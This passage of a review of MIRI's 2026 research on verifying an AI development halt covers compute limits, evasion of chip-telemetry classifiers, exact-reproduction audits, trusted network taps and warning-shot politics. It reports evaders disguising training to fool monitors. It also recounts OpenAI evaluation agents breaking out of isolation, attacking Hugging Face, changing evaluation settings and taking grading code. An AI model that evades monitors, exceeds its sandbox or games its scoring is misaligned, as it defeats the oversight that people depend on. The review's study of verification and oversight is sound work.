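To fix this, Rahman proposes counting memory as well as speed. Fifty older A100 chips are about as fast as 16 H100s but have three times as much memory, so a site using them can hold a larger model without crossing the limit. If owners also had to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, an evader would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and reaching $10^{25}$ FLOP would cost roughly 50% more. A government could easily pay that, so the amendment helps mainly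 because every additional site needs buyers, installers and repair staff, any of whom might reveal the evasion.

Among other countermeasures, Rahman rates both a chip registry with location checks and a whistleblower programme "high" against companies and private groups. Nothing rates above "medium" against a state, and whistleblowing rates "low". Rahman rejects monitoring internet traffic because an evader can disguise the small flows involved, and rejects capping household bandwidth because it would be extreme and unpopular.

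Rahman's paper also has some bearing on a separate question, how to limit communication between chips inside monitored data centres. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart guessed that better methods might cut the bandwidth needed for training to 13 megabytes per second. That is about 100 megabits per second, the same speed Rahman gives the evader, so most of the progress they allowed for seems to have happened. They proposed a limit of 1 megabit per second. Rahman's slowest case is 10 megabits per second, at which a training run of $10^{25}$ FLOP costs about 90 times as much as at 100. The 2024 limit would therefore probably still hinder training, but with less margin than Scher and Thiergart wanted. In July 2026 MIRI posted a further project on such limits, from the research programme SPAR.

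### Recognising training from a chip's power and temperature

The draft would let large clusters keep running existing models, so inspectors need to be able to tell if some of the chips start training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether training can be detected from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Taking the readings once a second does not slow the chip, and they do not expose the model or its data.

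Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and unrelated work on nine kinds of chip, then trained a classifier to label 30-second stretches of them. It labelled 98.2% of the stretches correctly, but mislabelled about 3% of those that contained no training. If that rate held in a data centre where 10,000 chips were doing only permitted work, the classifier would flag about 300 of them at any moment, so a single alarm would be weak evidence of a violation. Inspectors could set the classifier to raise fewer alarms, but it would then miss more training.

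Rahman and Tajdari also ran a five-round contest in which they played both evader and detector. As evaders, they throttled the chip, mixed training with inference, or made training look like cryptocurrency mining. A classifier trained only on undisguised workloads missed one of these disguises every time. After they retrained it on a disguise, it always caught that one. It did worse on disguises left out of its training, but still caught at least 90% of cases in 15 of the 20 families tested.

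In the last round, the evader could study the classifier's inner workings and escaped detection up to 94% of the time. After Rahman and Tajdari retrained the classifier on similar attacks, it caught between 43% and 87% of new ones. The hardest attack to detect was fine-tuning that changed few of the model's parameters and was hidden among a lot of inference.

Training is difficult to disguise because it requires more computation than inference. To learn from a piece of text, a model has to process it once, as in inference, and then calculate how to change its weights, which takes about twice as much computation as the first step. An evader can spread out or reduce this extra computation but cannot train without it.

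The weak spot involves single chips, so it matters little under the draft's limits. One H100 would need over three years to exceed the limit on further training, even if its operator did not slow it down to avoid detection. When Rahman and Tajdari disguised training across several chips, the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it. However, the evader in those tests had not studied the classifier, and the tests covered single servers with at most eight chips, whereas large training runs use thousands. Like the 2024 bandwidth limit, the classifier would also miss the generation of training material, which it would correctly label as inference.

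The method works only if nobody has falsified the readings. A cloud company can rely on its own machines to report what a customer is doing, but a government that owns the machines could feed inspectors false numbers. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say the method needs tamper-resistant readings, signed transmission and protected monitoring software, but they leave that hardware for others to build.

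### Reproducing an answer bit for bit

Inspectors can also ask an operator what a chip computed, repeat the calculation and compare the results. But the two results usually match only approximately. An operator could hide messages in the small differences, or alter its software to run undeclared work, and blame the mismatch on the hardware. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows how to make the results match exactly, so that an operator can't use this excuse.

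The differences come from rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of addition affects the total. With three digits,

$$(1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 = 1.00 \qquad \text{but} \qquad 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) = 1.01$$

AI chips add huge numbers of terms in parallel, and people often treat the resulting variation as random. Cankaya found that it almost never is. Repeated runs gave identical results down to the last bit as long as five things stayed the same:

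- the model of chip
- the exact weights
- the way the operator divides the model among chips
- the software versions
- the batch size, meaning how many requests the chips process together

Only the batch size changes during normal operation, so an operator has to log one more number per step. The exceptions were a few models whose software lets parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, and operators can avoid that software.

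An inspector may not have the same chips as the operator, or may not trust them. Cankaya therefore wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. In one test it predicted 71 million intermediate values from the small language model Qwen3-4B without error. It failed in one case, short inputs on the H100, where Nvidia's software sometimes uses a proprietary routine. The imitation has to be exact because, when Cankaya simply repeated the computation on a different chip, the effect of a false batch size did not stand out from the ordinary differences between chips.

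Inspectors would check only a random sample. If a fraction $p$ of the operator's records is false, the chance that $k$ checks find at least one false record is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 records gives inspectors a 96% chance of catching the operator, however large the data centre is. Cankaya's figures imply that about 30 ordinary processors could do these checks daily for a large model, or a few hundred if the records were much longer than usual. But the estimate assumes the 3,200 records come from only 50 batches, and a clever operator would falsify whole batches. Sampling 50 batches would then catch the operator only 5% of the time. Inspectors could sample many more batches, but this would take correspondingly more computing power.

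The method also covers less than inspectors would like. Cankaya tested it only on inference. Training software more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order, although leading developers increasingly avoid this for their own reasons. The imitation program does not yet cover chips from other makers or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each word and include most frontier systems. A perfect match proves that the declared calculation gives the declared answer, but not that the chips did nothing else.

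### A system for governments that distrust each other's machines

Repeating declared work requires a checking facility that both sides trust, and Scher and Thiergart had thought building one might take up to six years. In June, Cankaya proposed a way around this in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. The paper is a working draft, published partly so that experts would point out its mistakes.

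Arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a treaty could trust, and Cankaya says they have failed at anything beyond extremely simple chips. In the new design, both sides need to trust only parts simple enough to inspect, such as glass splitters that copy the light in a fibre. Small devices called network taps record all traffic into and out of a group of AI chips. The operator keeps the data, and the taps send the other government only hashes, which are short fingerprints that reveal nothing about the data but would change if anyone altered it.

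To check something, the inspecting government picks some hashes, and the operator must produce the matching data. The data goes into a sealed room in the operator's facility, where at least three sets of computers examine it separately, one trusted by each government and one by a third party. The results leave the room only if they agree.

Cankaya wants a system that governments can add to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%. It does not have to be perfect, because a state that joined the agreement wants to avoid getting caught. Such a state will refrain from cheating if

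$$P(\text{caught}) \times \text{cost of getting caught} > \text{expected gain}$$

This is reasonable for ordinary cheating, but it works less well if a leader expects superintelligence to bring permanent dominance, because the gain might then exceed any penalty. Deterrence by sabotage had the same weakness.

Cameras and guards have to watch the building constantly, because the taps are useless if the operator can smuggle data around them, for example by radio or through the power lines. Monitoring training is harder than monitoring inference, because the taps would have to surround the whole cluster or cope with much faster links. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* makes a similar proposal that does not require exact matches. The operator shows that permitted work predicts the data leaving the chips well, which leaves little room in that data to hide the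 results of other work.

### One inspection from start to finish

The papers do not fully specify how the techniques fit together, but an inspection might start from a registered data centre's declaration that it only answers users' questions with an approved model.

1. A user sends a question. The taps record it and the answer as part of the general traffic, and both governments receive the same hashes. The operator stores the data and logs the model, software and batch size.
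2. Telemetry from one rack looks like training for several hours. That could be one of the many false alarms, so the inspecting government asks for records from that rack as well as its usual random sample.
3. The operator delivers the data to the sealed room. If some is missing or does not match its hashes, the operator has failed the check.
4. The computers in the room repeat the declared work. In this case the hashes match but the answers differ in their last digits, in a way that would fit a larger batch than the operator declared. The chips may have processed requests that appear nowhere in the records.
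5. The computers agree on the mismatch and release only the hashes of the suspicious records. If they had disagreed, they would have released nothing, and the disagreement would have triggered an investigation of its own.
6. Investigators look for an innocent cause, such as a faulty chip or an unrecorded software update. If they find none, they can demand more records, interview staff and read the code that was running.

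The engineering work does not cover the last step, which is deciding whether a fault resulted from error or malice. Cankaya says the two governments must agree beforehand on a procedure for reaching that finding, and asks readers for ideas on what it should be. The agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every fault as cheating, but if operators can explain away every anomaly, nobody will fear detection. Under the draft agreement, the case would then go to a council on which the accused country may have a veto.

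The inspection also starts from a registered site, and none of these techniques finds undeclared chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), the study behind the network taps, explicitly excludes that problem.

### Checking that research has stopped

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could verify the draft agreement's ban on some AI research. Scher, too, finds secret data centres the hardest problem. About half of the innovations in Barnett's sample needed no more than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

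Scher lists 28 measures for verifying a ban. Some are meant to find secret projects through whistleblowers, intelligence agencies, interviews and sting operations in which agents pose as recruiters for an illegal laboratory. Others monitor organisations that have declared themselves, for example by having AI systems review all their code. A third group checks what declared chips are being used for, and the rest aim to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

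As in the 2024 catalogue, the measures that rely on people could start almost immediately. The model for rewarding whistleblowers is an American programme for reporting financial fraud, which has paid informants over $2 billion since 2010. Most checks on the use of chips need much more development. One of the most useful would be to review every training run on a large monitored cluster for unfamiliar methods. A secret laboratory could still discover new methods on a few hidden chips, but it could not use those methods in a large run at a monitored site without revealing them to inspectors.

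Automating AI research would make verification harder in one way and easier in another. Once AI systems can do the research, a secret project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model, with no experts who might defect. But far fewer people would object to constant surveillance of an AI system than of a scientist. Scher warns that governments could use several of the measures for political repression.

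The paper does not specify which research to restrict, and until someone does, nobody can say how well verification would work. Inspectors could enforce a ban on all new training partly through telemetry, but a ban on ideas that might improve general AI would require them to read code and judge what it might lead to. Scher remains uncertain how easy verification would be overall.

Scher's guess, explicitly speculative, is that a ban would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, mostly because people and investors avoid crime. If progress fell in proportion, ten years at a tenth of the old pace would bring about one ordinary year's improvement, or a threefold fall in the computation needed for a given ability. Rahman's assumption of 50% a year is far gloomier:

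$$1.5^{10} \approx 58$$

Progress may not fall in proportion to effort, since the remaining researchers would try the best ideas first. Still, an agreement that required officials to cut the training limit by a factor of 58 over ten years would be much harsher than one that required a factor of three. The team has not settled which to expect.

### How ready the hardware is

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an outside assessment published shortly before these papers, rated 20 mechanisms on a scale from deployable now to speculative. The deployable ones include cloud companies' billing records, coarse monitoring of power use, export controls and physical inspections. The ones a treaty needs most are the least mature: meters on the chip that count its operations, cryptographic proof of how someone trained a model, and off-switches built into the hardware. Ansari cites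 an estimate that on-chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. By then, chip manufacturing may have spread to more companies, and governments would have lost much of their control over it.

The team's work changes this assessment in two ways. Ansari noted that nobody had systematically tested whether workload classifiers withstand deliberate evasion, and Rahman and Tajdari published such a test two months later. Cankaya's system mostly avoids the immature mechanisms because it puts taps and guards around existing chips and does not need new ones. It does not rely on trusted execution environments, the sealed areas inside chips that played a large part in the team's 2024 catalogue of methods, because rival states are unlikely to trust the companies that make them. One of MIRI's research fellows studied those environments separately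 in June.

But several parts of Cankaya's proposed design exist only as research prototypes or not at all. The design also shifts much of the verification work to physical inspection, which Ansari rates as deployable but too labour-intensive for continuous use. Telemetry still needs protected hardware whenever the owner of the chips is the suspect, and Ansari's long timelines apply to that hardware. Governments that want to start sooner could do so without this technology if they gave inspectors enough access.

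### What each result is for

The telemetry classifier is the clearest case of a result that works better in a mild regime than in a strict one. If governments wanted only reports on large training runs, as SB 53 and the AI Act broadly require, it would be useful straight away. A developer might avoid a reporting threshold by splitting a run among several cloud companies, but each company could use the classifier to see which customers are training. Customers cannot tamper with the readings, so this use does not require the missing hardware.

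The reverse is true of distributed training. Using it to evade SB 53 would require $3.8 billion of hardware, which hardly anyone would buy just to avoid some paperwork and outside scrutiny. At the draft agreement's limit, evasion would cost $1.6 million and give the evader something nobody else is allowed to have. Rahman's result therefore matters mainly if governments ban training above a low compute limit.

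Inspectors can use exact reproduction under either kind of regime, but a ban requires many more checks because it has to catch smaller training runs. At the speed the drafters assumed, a data centre with 100,000 H100s performs about $3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP in a year. A hidden run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would take up about 3% of that, and inspectors would need roughly 95 random checks for a 95% chance of finding a false record. A hidden run of $10^{24}$ FLOP would take up about 0.03% and require about 9,500 checks. A ban is easier to check in another respect, because large clusters would be doing only inference, for which both of Cankaya's papers are better suited. A regime that lets companies keep training has to monitor training too.

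Scher's paper has little purpose without a ban, because nobody needs to verify that research has stopped unless it is supposed to stop. Whistleblower protection and good records are worth having anyway. Scher and Rahman both start from the team's own draft agreement and try to close its gaps, as one would expect of researchers preparing for a halt.

The sample rules in Cankaya's paper would require developers to keep their models' written reasoning readable, report models during and after training, get approval before using them, and prevent certain uses. None of these rules would stop frontier development. They resemble the milder rules that Baker and colleagues had in mind, such as requiring a risk assessment before a powerful model is widely released. But Cankaya wants the checks to withstand cheating by the world's most capable governments, possibly with no exemption for military systems.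 Two rivals that accepted such inspections could use the same equipment to enforce a halt at every site they knew about.

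## How long a halt stays possible and what might prompt one

Much of the verification equipment that the team described in June 2026 would take years to build. That same month, Barnett asked in *The Closing Window* (2026) whether governments would still be able to stop AI development by the time they wanted to. A December 2025 post on the team's blog estimates how fast training is getting cheaper, and an August 2026 post considers whether an accident would move governments to act.

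### Fifteen ways to lose the option

For Barnett, a halt remains possible as long as major governments could impose sufficient restrictions if they came to believe that frontier development was too dangerous. The paper describes 15 developments that would make a plan based on the November 2025 draft agreement more costly, harder to enforce or impossible.

| How hard to reverse | Developments |
|---|---|
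| Almost impossible | Better training methods; new kinds of AI, or more capability from longer reasoning; the training of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of such a model; the release of AI that can survive and spread by itself |
| Difficult | Too many untracked chips; chip factories in too many places; distributed training; failed research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
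| Reversible | Ways to fool chip monitoring; the influence of AI companies; states that refuse inspections; weak enforcement |

Barnett does not rank the 15 developments by importance, but the paper maps how they affect one another. The training of a catastrophically dangerous model stands out because eight of the other 14 developments can lead directly to it and it is hard to undo. The term covers models that could cause a catastrophe themselves, substantially help to build one that would, or be modified to do either.

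This development matters so much because a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. As long as no dangerous model exists, inspectors can concentrate on large clusters and let people use AI freely. Once one exists, they have to watch every cluster that could run it. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because the weights of even the best open models take up only about a terabyte, developers make many copies during ordinary training, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that no copy is left.

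The problem with chips grows more gradually. Most AI computing power is in a few large data centres, but a small share of a huge stock may be enough for a forbidden training run. Smuggled chips leave no formal records, and governments that expect a ban might stockpile chips beforehand or keep inspectors out of military sites. If governments stopped trusting the monitoring equipment, they could still switch off their chips and let rivals verify that they were off. But people would then lose the use of existing AI, which would make a halt far more expensive.

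Barnett rates three of the five political obstacles as reversible, including states' refusal to accept inspectors. Although governments cannot erase knowledge of a training method, they can change their minds about a treaty.

Barnett gives no date by which governments must act, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until it is trained. The paper therefore recommends acting early. Governments would require chips to have location checks that owners cannot turn off, steer small buyers toward renting chips over the cloud, and keep chip-making equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections. They would also make developers report their models' abilities, and the United States and China would exchange information. Barnett calls the costs relatively small, though small companies that want to own their chips might disagree, and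 notes that these measures "do not constitute a halt".

There may also be less time for a halt than the paper suggests. Barnett assumes that existing systems are not catastrophically dangerous, yet the definition includes models that can speed up AI research enough to produce a dangerous successor. In November, METR judged that Anthropic's July models may have crossed an early-warning threshold. This suggests that governments have limited time left for the milder kind of halt, in which everyone keeps the AI they already have, although it doesn't show that a model meeting the definition exists.

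### How fast a training limit loses its force

Better training methods weaken any fixed limit on compute, and estimates of how quickly they do so range from 3 to 60 times a year. The high figure comes from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, Scher picked out the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to see how fast the requirement was falling. The average of these lines, with weights that Scher chose by judgement, was a fall of 1.76 orders of magnitude a year:

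$$10^{1.76} \approx 57$$

Scher rounded this up to 60. The median line gave only 16.

The method is noisy, and 60 was only one of its results. The slowest line showed the requirement falling twofold a year and the fastest about 30,000-fold. One commenter suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result by setting a high starting point. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The commenter accepted this but still considered the results too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks and newer models use more computation when they answer. Both agreed that threefold was too low. Scher's best guess, after considering other evidence, was 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

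Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing model's ability falls. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models that comes from better methods, for a given growth in compute. It is harder to measure because it requires estimating how an older design would have performed if trained with far more compute. Catch-up may well be faster, since developers can train a new model on a stronger one's output and already know that the goal is achievable.

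Most other estimates are lower. The familiar figure of threefold a year comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues that covered 2012 to 2023 and only the first phase of training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes three estimates of between three- and fourfold, one of them a guess by Amodei. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a different team led by Ho put the gain at about sixfold. They assumed that

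$$\text{capability} = k \log(\text{compute}) + b$$

where $b$ represents the quality of a model's methods. They estimated $k$ from families of similar models and then tracked how $b$ rose over time. Scher objected that their value of $k$ depended on just 12 of Meta's Llama models. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues also tried essentially the same approach as Scher and got a median of about 10, with results from 2 to 400, but they trusted it less. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten.

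Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, the threshold in both Biden's executive order and California's SB 53. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so limits on chips might slow the discovery of better methods more than Barnett's 2025 study of published innovations suggested.

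Those Claude models are a useful test of the draft agreement's limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP on new models. Suppose a model takes $10^{26}$ FLOP to train today, 100 times the limit. The limit would allow an equally capable model after $\ln 100 / \ln g$ years, where $g$ is the yearly gain. This is the same formula used earlier to calculate how soon a training run becomes small enough to hide.

| Yearly gain | Time at the usual pace of research | Time at a tenth of that pace |
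|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 years | 42 years |
| 6× | 2.6 years | 26 years |
| 60× | 1.1 years | 11 years |

The last column shows why the team wants to restrict research as well as training. It uses the cautious end of Scher's guess about how much a ban would reduce research effort, and assumes progress would slow in proportion. Barnett thinks governments would need some research restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months. Without them, a single consumer graphics card might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model.

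However, the 60-fold figure is a poor guide to how soon a legal training run could produce superintelligence. During a halt, developers could train small models on the output of the strongest existing models, which the agreement treats as safe. The small models might therefore keep catching up quickly until they were about as good. After that, there would be no stronger model to copy, and progress would probably be closer to the slower frontier rate.

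Epoch AI also thinks that most of the improvement may come from better data rather than new algorithms. If so, a ban aimed at new algorithms would miss much of the improvement, and officials would have to decide whether writing better training material counts as forbidden research.

### More reasoning instead of more training

Developers can also get more from a finished model by letting it reason for longer before it answers. Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this could make training compute thresholds much less useful. During a fellowship with the team under Barnett's mentorship, Ruiloba Portilla tested the argument in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026).

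In every period Ruiloba Portilla examined, extra reasoning helped less and less until it stopped helping. Models trained with more compute also did better at any given amount of reasoning. On one set of difficult science questions, the best models trained with about $10^{24}$ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens (pieces of words) to score 70%, 14 times the 111,300 needed by the best models trained with about $10^{25}$ FLOP. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, but both figures fall within earlier researchers' estimate of 10 to 100 times. So a model at the draft agreement's limit might match one trained with ten times as much compute, if its user paid for the extra reasoning, but it is much less likely to match one trained with a thousand times as much.

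Ord's other worry, which is harder to dismiss, is that a developer could have a model reason at length, train a successor of similar size on its best answers, and repeat the process. The cost of running the Intelligence Index at a given level of ability has been falling about 73-fold a year, so producing such answers is becoming very cheap. Ruiloba Portilla could not tell from public data whether companies were already using this cycle successfully. The draft agreement permits the reasoning step, which is ordinary inference, and relies on its limits on further training and new models to restrain the training step.

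### How long two rivals would keep to a pause

Even with a well-chosen limit, a pause could fail if one side no longer finds it worth keeping. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, models this problem for two countries, one six months ahead of the other. The paper is meant as a test for agreements like the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which includes a five-year pause.

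In the model, both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, so their computing power doubles every six months. If the country that is behind secretly resumes development at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it resumes after one year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it can use more chips for the same research. The gap between the two countries' systems stays the same during the pause, but the leader has less time to discover the violation and respond.

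Inspectors therefore have to work faster. Let $m$ be the rate at which they would discover a secret project, in discoveries per month, and let $w$ be the number of months in which a discovery still helps. They catch a violator in time with probability $1 - e^{-mw}$. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if both race. Compliance is at least as attractive as cheating when

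$$m \ge \frac{1}{w} \ln\!\left(\frac{3.2 - 1.0}{2.5 - 1.0}\right) \approx \frac{0.383}{w}$$

Monitoring at rate $m$ lowers each country's payoff by $27m$, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so the rate cannot exceed $1.5/27$, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only while the window $w$ is at least 6.9 months, and it shrinks to that length 18.9 months into the pause.

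Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period of possible cooperation to 31.8 months, close to the end of the 36-month pause in the example, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If the countries also commit to matching safety research and verify it, they can cooperate for 25.5 months. Cooperation is harder for rivals that are more alike. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for any agreement at the original cost of monitoring.

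Gan says these results follow from chosen inputs and are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. No evidence determines the payoffs. The model also counts being overtaken as a decisive loss, even though the original leader can still reach the most advanced AI first in Gan's simulation. And the monitoring that is just enough to deter cheating would catch only 32% of attempts in time, which would be a weak safeguard if a single successful attempt could kill everyone.

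Some of the inputs also differ from what MIRI has in mind. Time runs out in the model because chips accumulate, so a moratorium on making them, one of the plans the team compared in 2025, would remove the cause. Gan also assumes that a country which advances alone runs a 20% risk of catastrophe. If $p$ is that risk and the other numbers stay the same, successful cheating pays less than cooperation when

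$$5(1 - p) - 0.8 < 2.5$$

which means when $p$ is above 34%. Leaders who shared MIRI's view of the danger would have no reason to cheat, so persuading them might do more for a long halt than better inspections would.

Fear can also weaken an agreement in Gan's model, because the only punishment for cheating is that the other country resumes the race, and a country that fears the race may not do so. When Gan used the scenario's own risks, including an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, the threat to resume was not believable at first, and cooperation was possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. MIRI's draft relies on sanctions and, as a last resort, attacks on AI facilities, which do not require the punishing country to build dangerous AI.

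### Would an accident be enough?

Many people who work on AI governance expect governments to act after a "warning shot", usually a harmful event short of extinction. The team's *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) proposes eight conditions such an event would have to meet and applies most of them to several possible disasters.

A pandemic started with AI's help would certainly get people's attention. But scientists still have not settled where COVID-19 came from, and proving that AI had helped design a pathogen would be even harder. AI would probably also assist in the response, which would give companies a reason to develop it faster. Cyberattacks raise a similar difficulty. After a 2025 attack that used its model, Anthropic argued that the same abilities were crucial for defence. People pay most attention to disruption in their own lives. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial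 Pipeline, which left American drivers queuing for petrol, made a far greater impression than more sophisticated attacks on Ukraine's power grid.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, and OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI says that on July 19 five agents built on others' work to run commands on its own research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. The post leaves rogue AI systems to future research, but the conditions it describes fit this case fairly well.

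| Condition | The Hugging Face break-in | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to occur | It happened | Yes |
| Early enough to act on | No superintelligence existed yet, but nobody knows how much time is left | Probably |
| Visceral | It did little to disrupt ordinary people's lives | No |
| Sudden | The attack was sudden, but it followed more than two months of misbehaviour during training | Partly |
| Unexpected | Specialists had warned of such behaviour for years, though the scale was new | Partly |
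| Clearly caused by AI | OpenAI's own agents did it, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot" | Yes |
| Turns people against AI development | It brought criticism and a lawsuit, but better containment is an easier answer than a halt | Partly |
| A policy response is ready | MIRI had published a draft treaty, but milder policies had not yet been tried and failed | Partly |

The break-in is much easier to blame on AI than a pandemic would be, but it is also much less frightening. The reaction has been stronger than the table might suggest. It includes slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic, the autumn's calls for a slower pace, and a lawsuit California filed against OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. It is hard to know how much of this reaction the break-in caused, since models were also becoming more capable very quickly. A lawsuit against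 one company also falls far short of an agreement between the United States and China.

The essay *Warning shots* treats the incident as grounds for hope. It argues that most people are not paying attention to the danger or do not understand it, so smaller incidents and deliberate efforts such as open letters could eventually be enough without a catastrophe. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, is more pessimistic. It argues that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake and leave people time to shut it down, so any disaster that humanity survives will probably involve much weaker AI, and companies can then blame its users. The team's post is closer to this view. It concludes that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response, and that policymakers should not wait for one.

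### Doubt about the timing

The team's doubts in these works are about whether governments will act in time. The warning shots post opens by asserting that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, and Barnett wants to protect the option of a halt because governments may need it. This uncertainty also creates the urgency, since governments could reasonably wait for more evidence if they could stop AI development whenever they liked.

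An official who rejects a halt could still adopt every recommendation in *The Closing Window*, because, as Barnett notes, the infrastructure needed for a halt is largely the same as that needed to slow development or require particular safety techniques. But Barnett judges the measures by whether they keep a halt possible, and thinks they would be less useful if governments would settle for a much lower level of safety.

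The warning shots post ends by departing slightly from the view of MIRI's leaders. It says governments might reach effective rules in many steps, including "the iterative implementation of imperfect policy", and asks whether there is enough time for this and how to tell useful steps from harmful ones. MIRI's 2024 communications strategy was more dismissive of compromise, although MIRI's leaders also supported interim measures. Barnett's ratings suggest one way to choose between such measures: start with those that prevent something irreversible. On that basis, a law that tracked AI chips would be worth having even if it did nothing else, while a law that only made companies publish their safety policies would leave them free to train a model that nobody could reliably delete.

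## Staff views and MIRI's common position in late 2026

MIRI checks the team's papers for consistency with its goals, so they are less likely to show dissent than talks, interviews and personal posts, where MIRI gives staff some freedom to express their own views. Essays in its Single Author Series carry a notice that they give the author's own opinions and "do not claim to speak for all of MIRI". Scher's Bluesky profile has a similar disclaimer.

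MIRI's staff could all want a halt and still disagree about how likely it is, what governments should do first and how to describe it. Those disagreements would not mean much. It would matter more if someone on the staff thought a milder policy would be enough.

### What people at MIRI want stopped

In August 2025, three months before the team published its draft agreement, Scher presented an earlier version in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* Scher warned that colleagues had not reviewed the slides and might disagree with parts of them. Scher still argued for the basic policy MIRI's leaders want, a global treaty that stops AI well short of superintelligence. Scher wanted governments to stop now or fairly soon, because nobody knows how much further AI can advance before it becomes too dangerous.

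Scher was still making MIRI's case in November 2026. *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), from the Washington State public affairs broadcaster TVW, quotes Scher on "our concern at MIRI" that superintelligence built with current methods would go catastrophically wrong.

The leaders have been at least as firm. Soares told an interviewer in October that governments should halt the training of general-purpose AI, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* (2026). He put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 50%, though he doesn't consider it inevitable. In a May interview, Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), Bourgon said it would be great to build superintelligence eventually if people could really steer it, since most of the big improvements in human welfare have come from applying intelligence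 to problems. This fits MIRI's position that the halt should end some day.

MIRI's descriptions of the halt vary more than its staff's aims seem to. *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), the June newsletter that launched MIRI's news service, called for a global halt to frontier AI development. MIRI's wording is milder on its homepage and harsher on its "About" page.

| Who | What should stop | What they add |
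|---|---|---|
| MIRI, homepage | The creation of ASI | Delay it "for as long as necessary" |
| MIRI, "About" page | AI development "altogether" | Until somebody has solved alignment |
| MIRI, June 2026 newsletter | Frontier AI development, worldwide | The US government should lead the coordination |
| Soares, October 2026 | Training of general-purpose AI | Researchers should work on specialised AI instead, for example for cancer research |
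| Scher, August 2025 | Large training runs and AI research | People could keep running existing models and doing small experiments |

Taken literally, the "About" page would forbid a hospital to improve its software for reading X-rays, which both Soares and the draft agreement would allow. The homepage asks for a delay, which many people who only want to slow AI down could support. It's more likely that different people wrote these short public summaries at different times, and that nobody checked them against the draft agreement, than that MIRI has two factions.

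There is also a collective statement, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which gives "the current view of MIRI's research scientists" that smarter-than-human AI would bring an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone developed it this decade. It is not a poll, and Soares and Yudkowsky were among the six people who wrote it, so it is partly the leaders' account of what the scientists think. Still, Scher's public remarks are consistent with it, as are the posts and papers that Barnett and Abecassis have signed, including those that recommend measures short of a halt. None of these people has publicly called a lesser policy sufficient.

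### Different odds and different reasons

The staff agree less about the odds. Scher's main claim in the August talk was that the treaty would keep AI from advancing very much if governments implemented it. Scher then listed reasons they might not. Private companies develop AI, whereas governments own nuclear weapons. The same improvements make AI both more useful and more dangerous, and people are not yet as horrified by it as they are by chemical or biological weapons.

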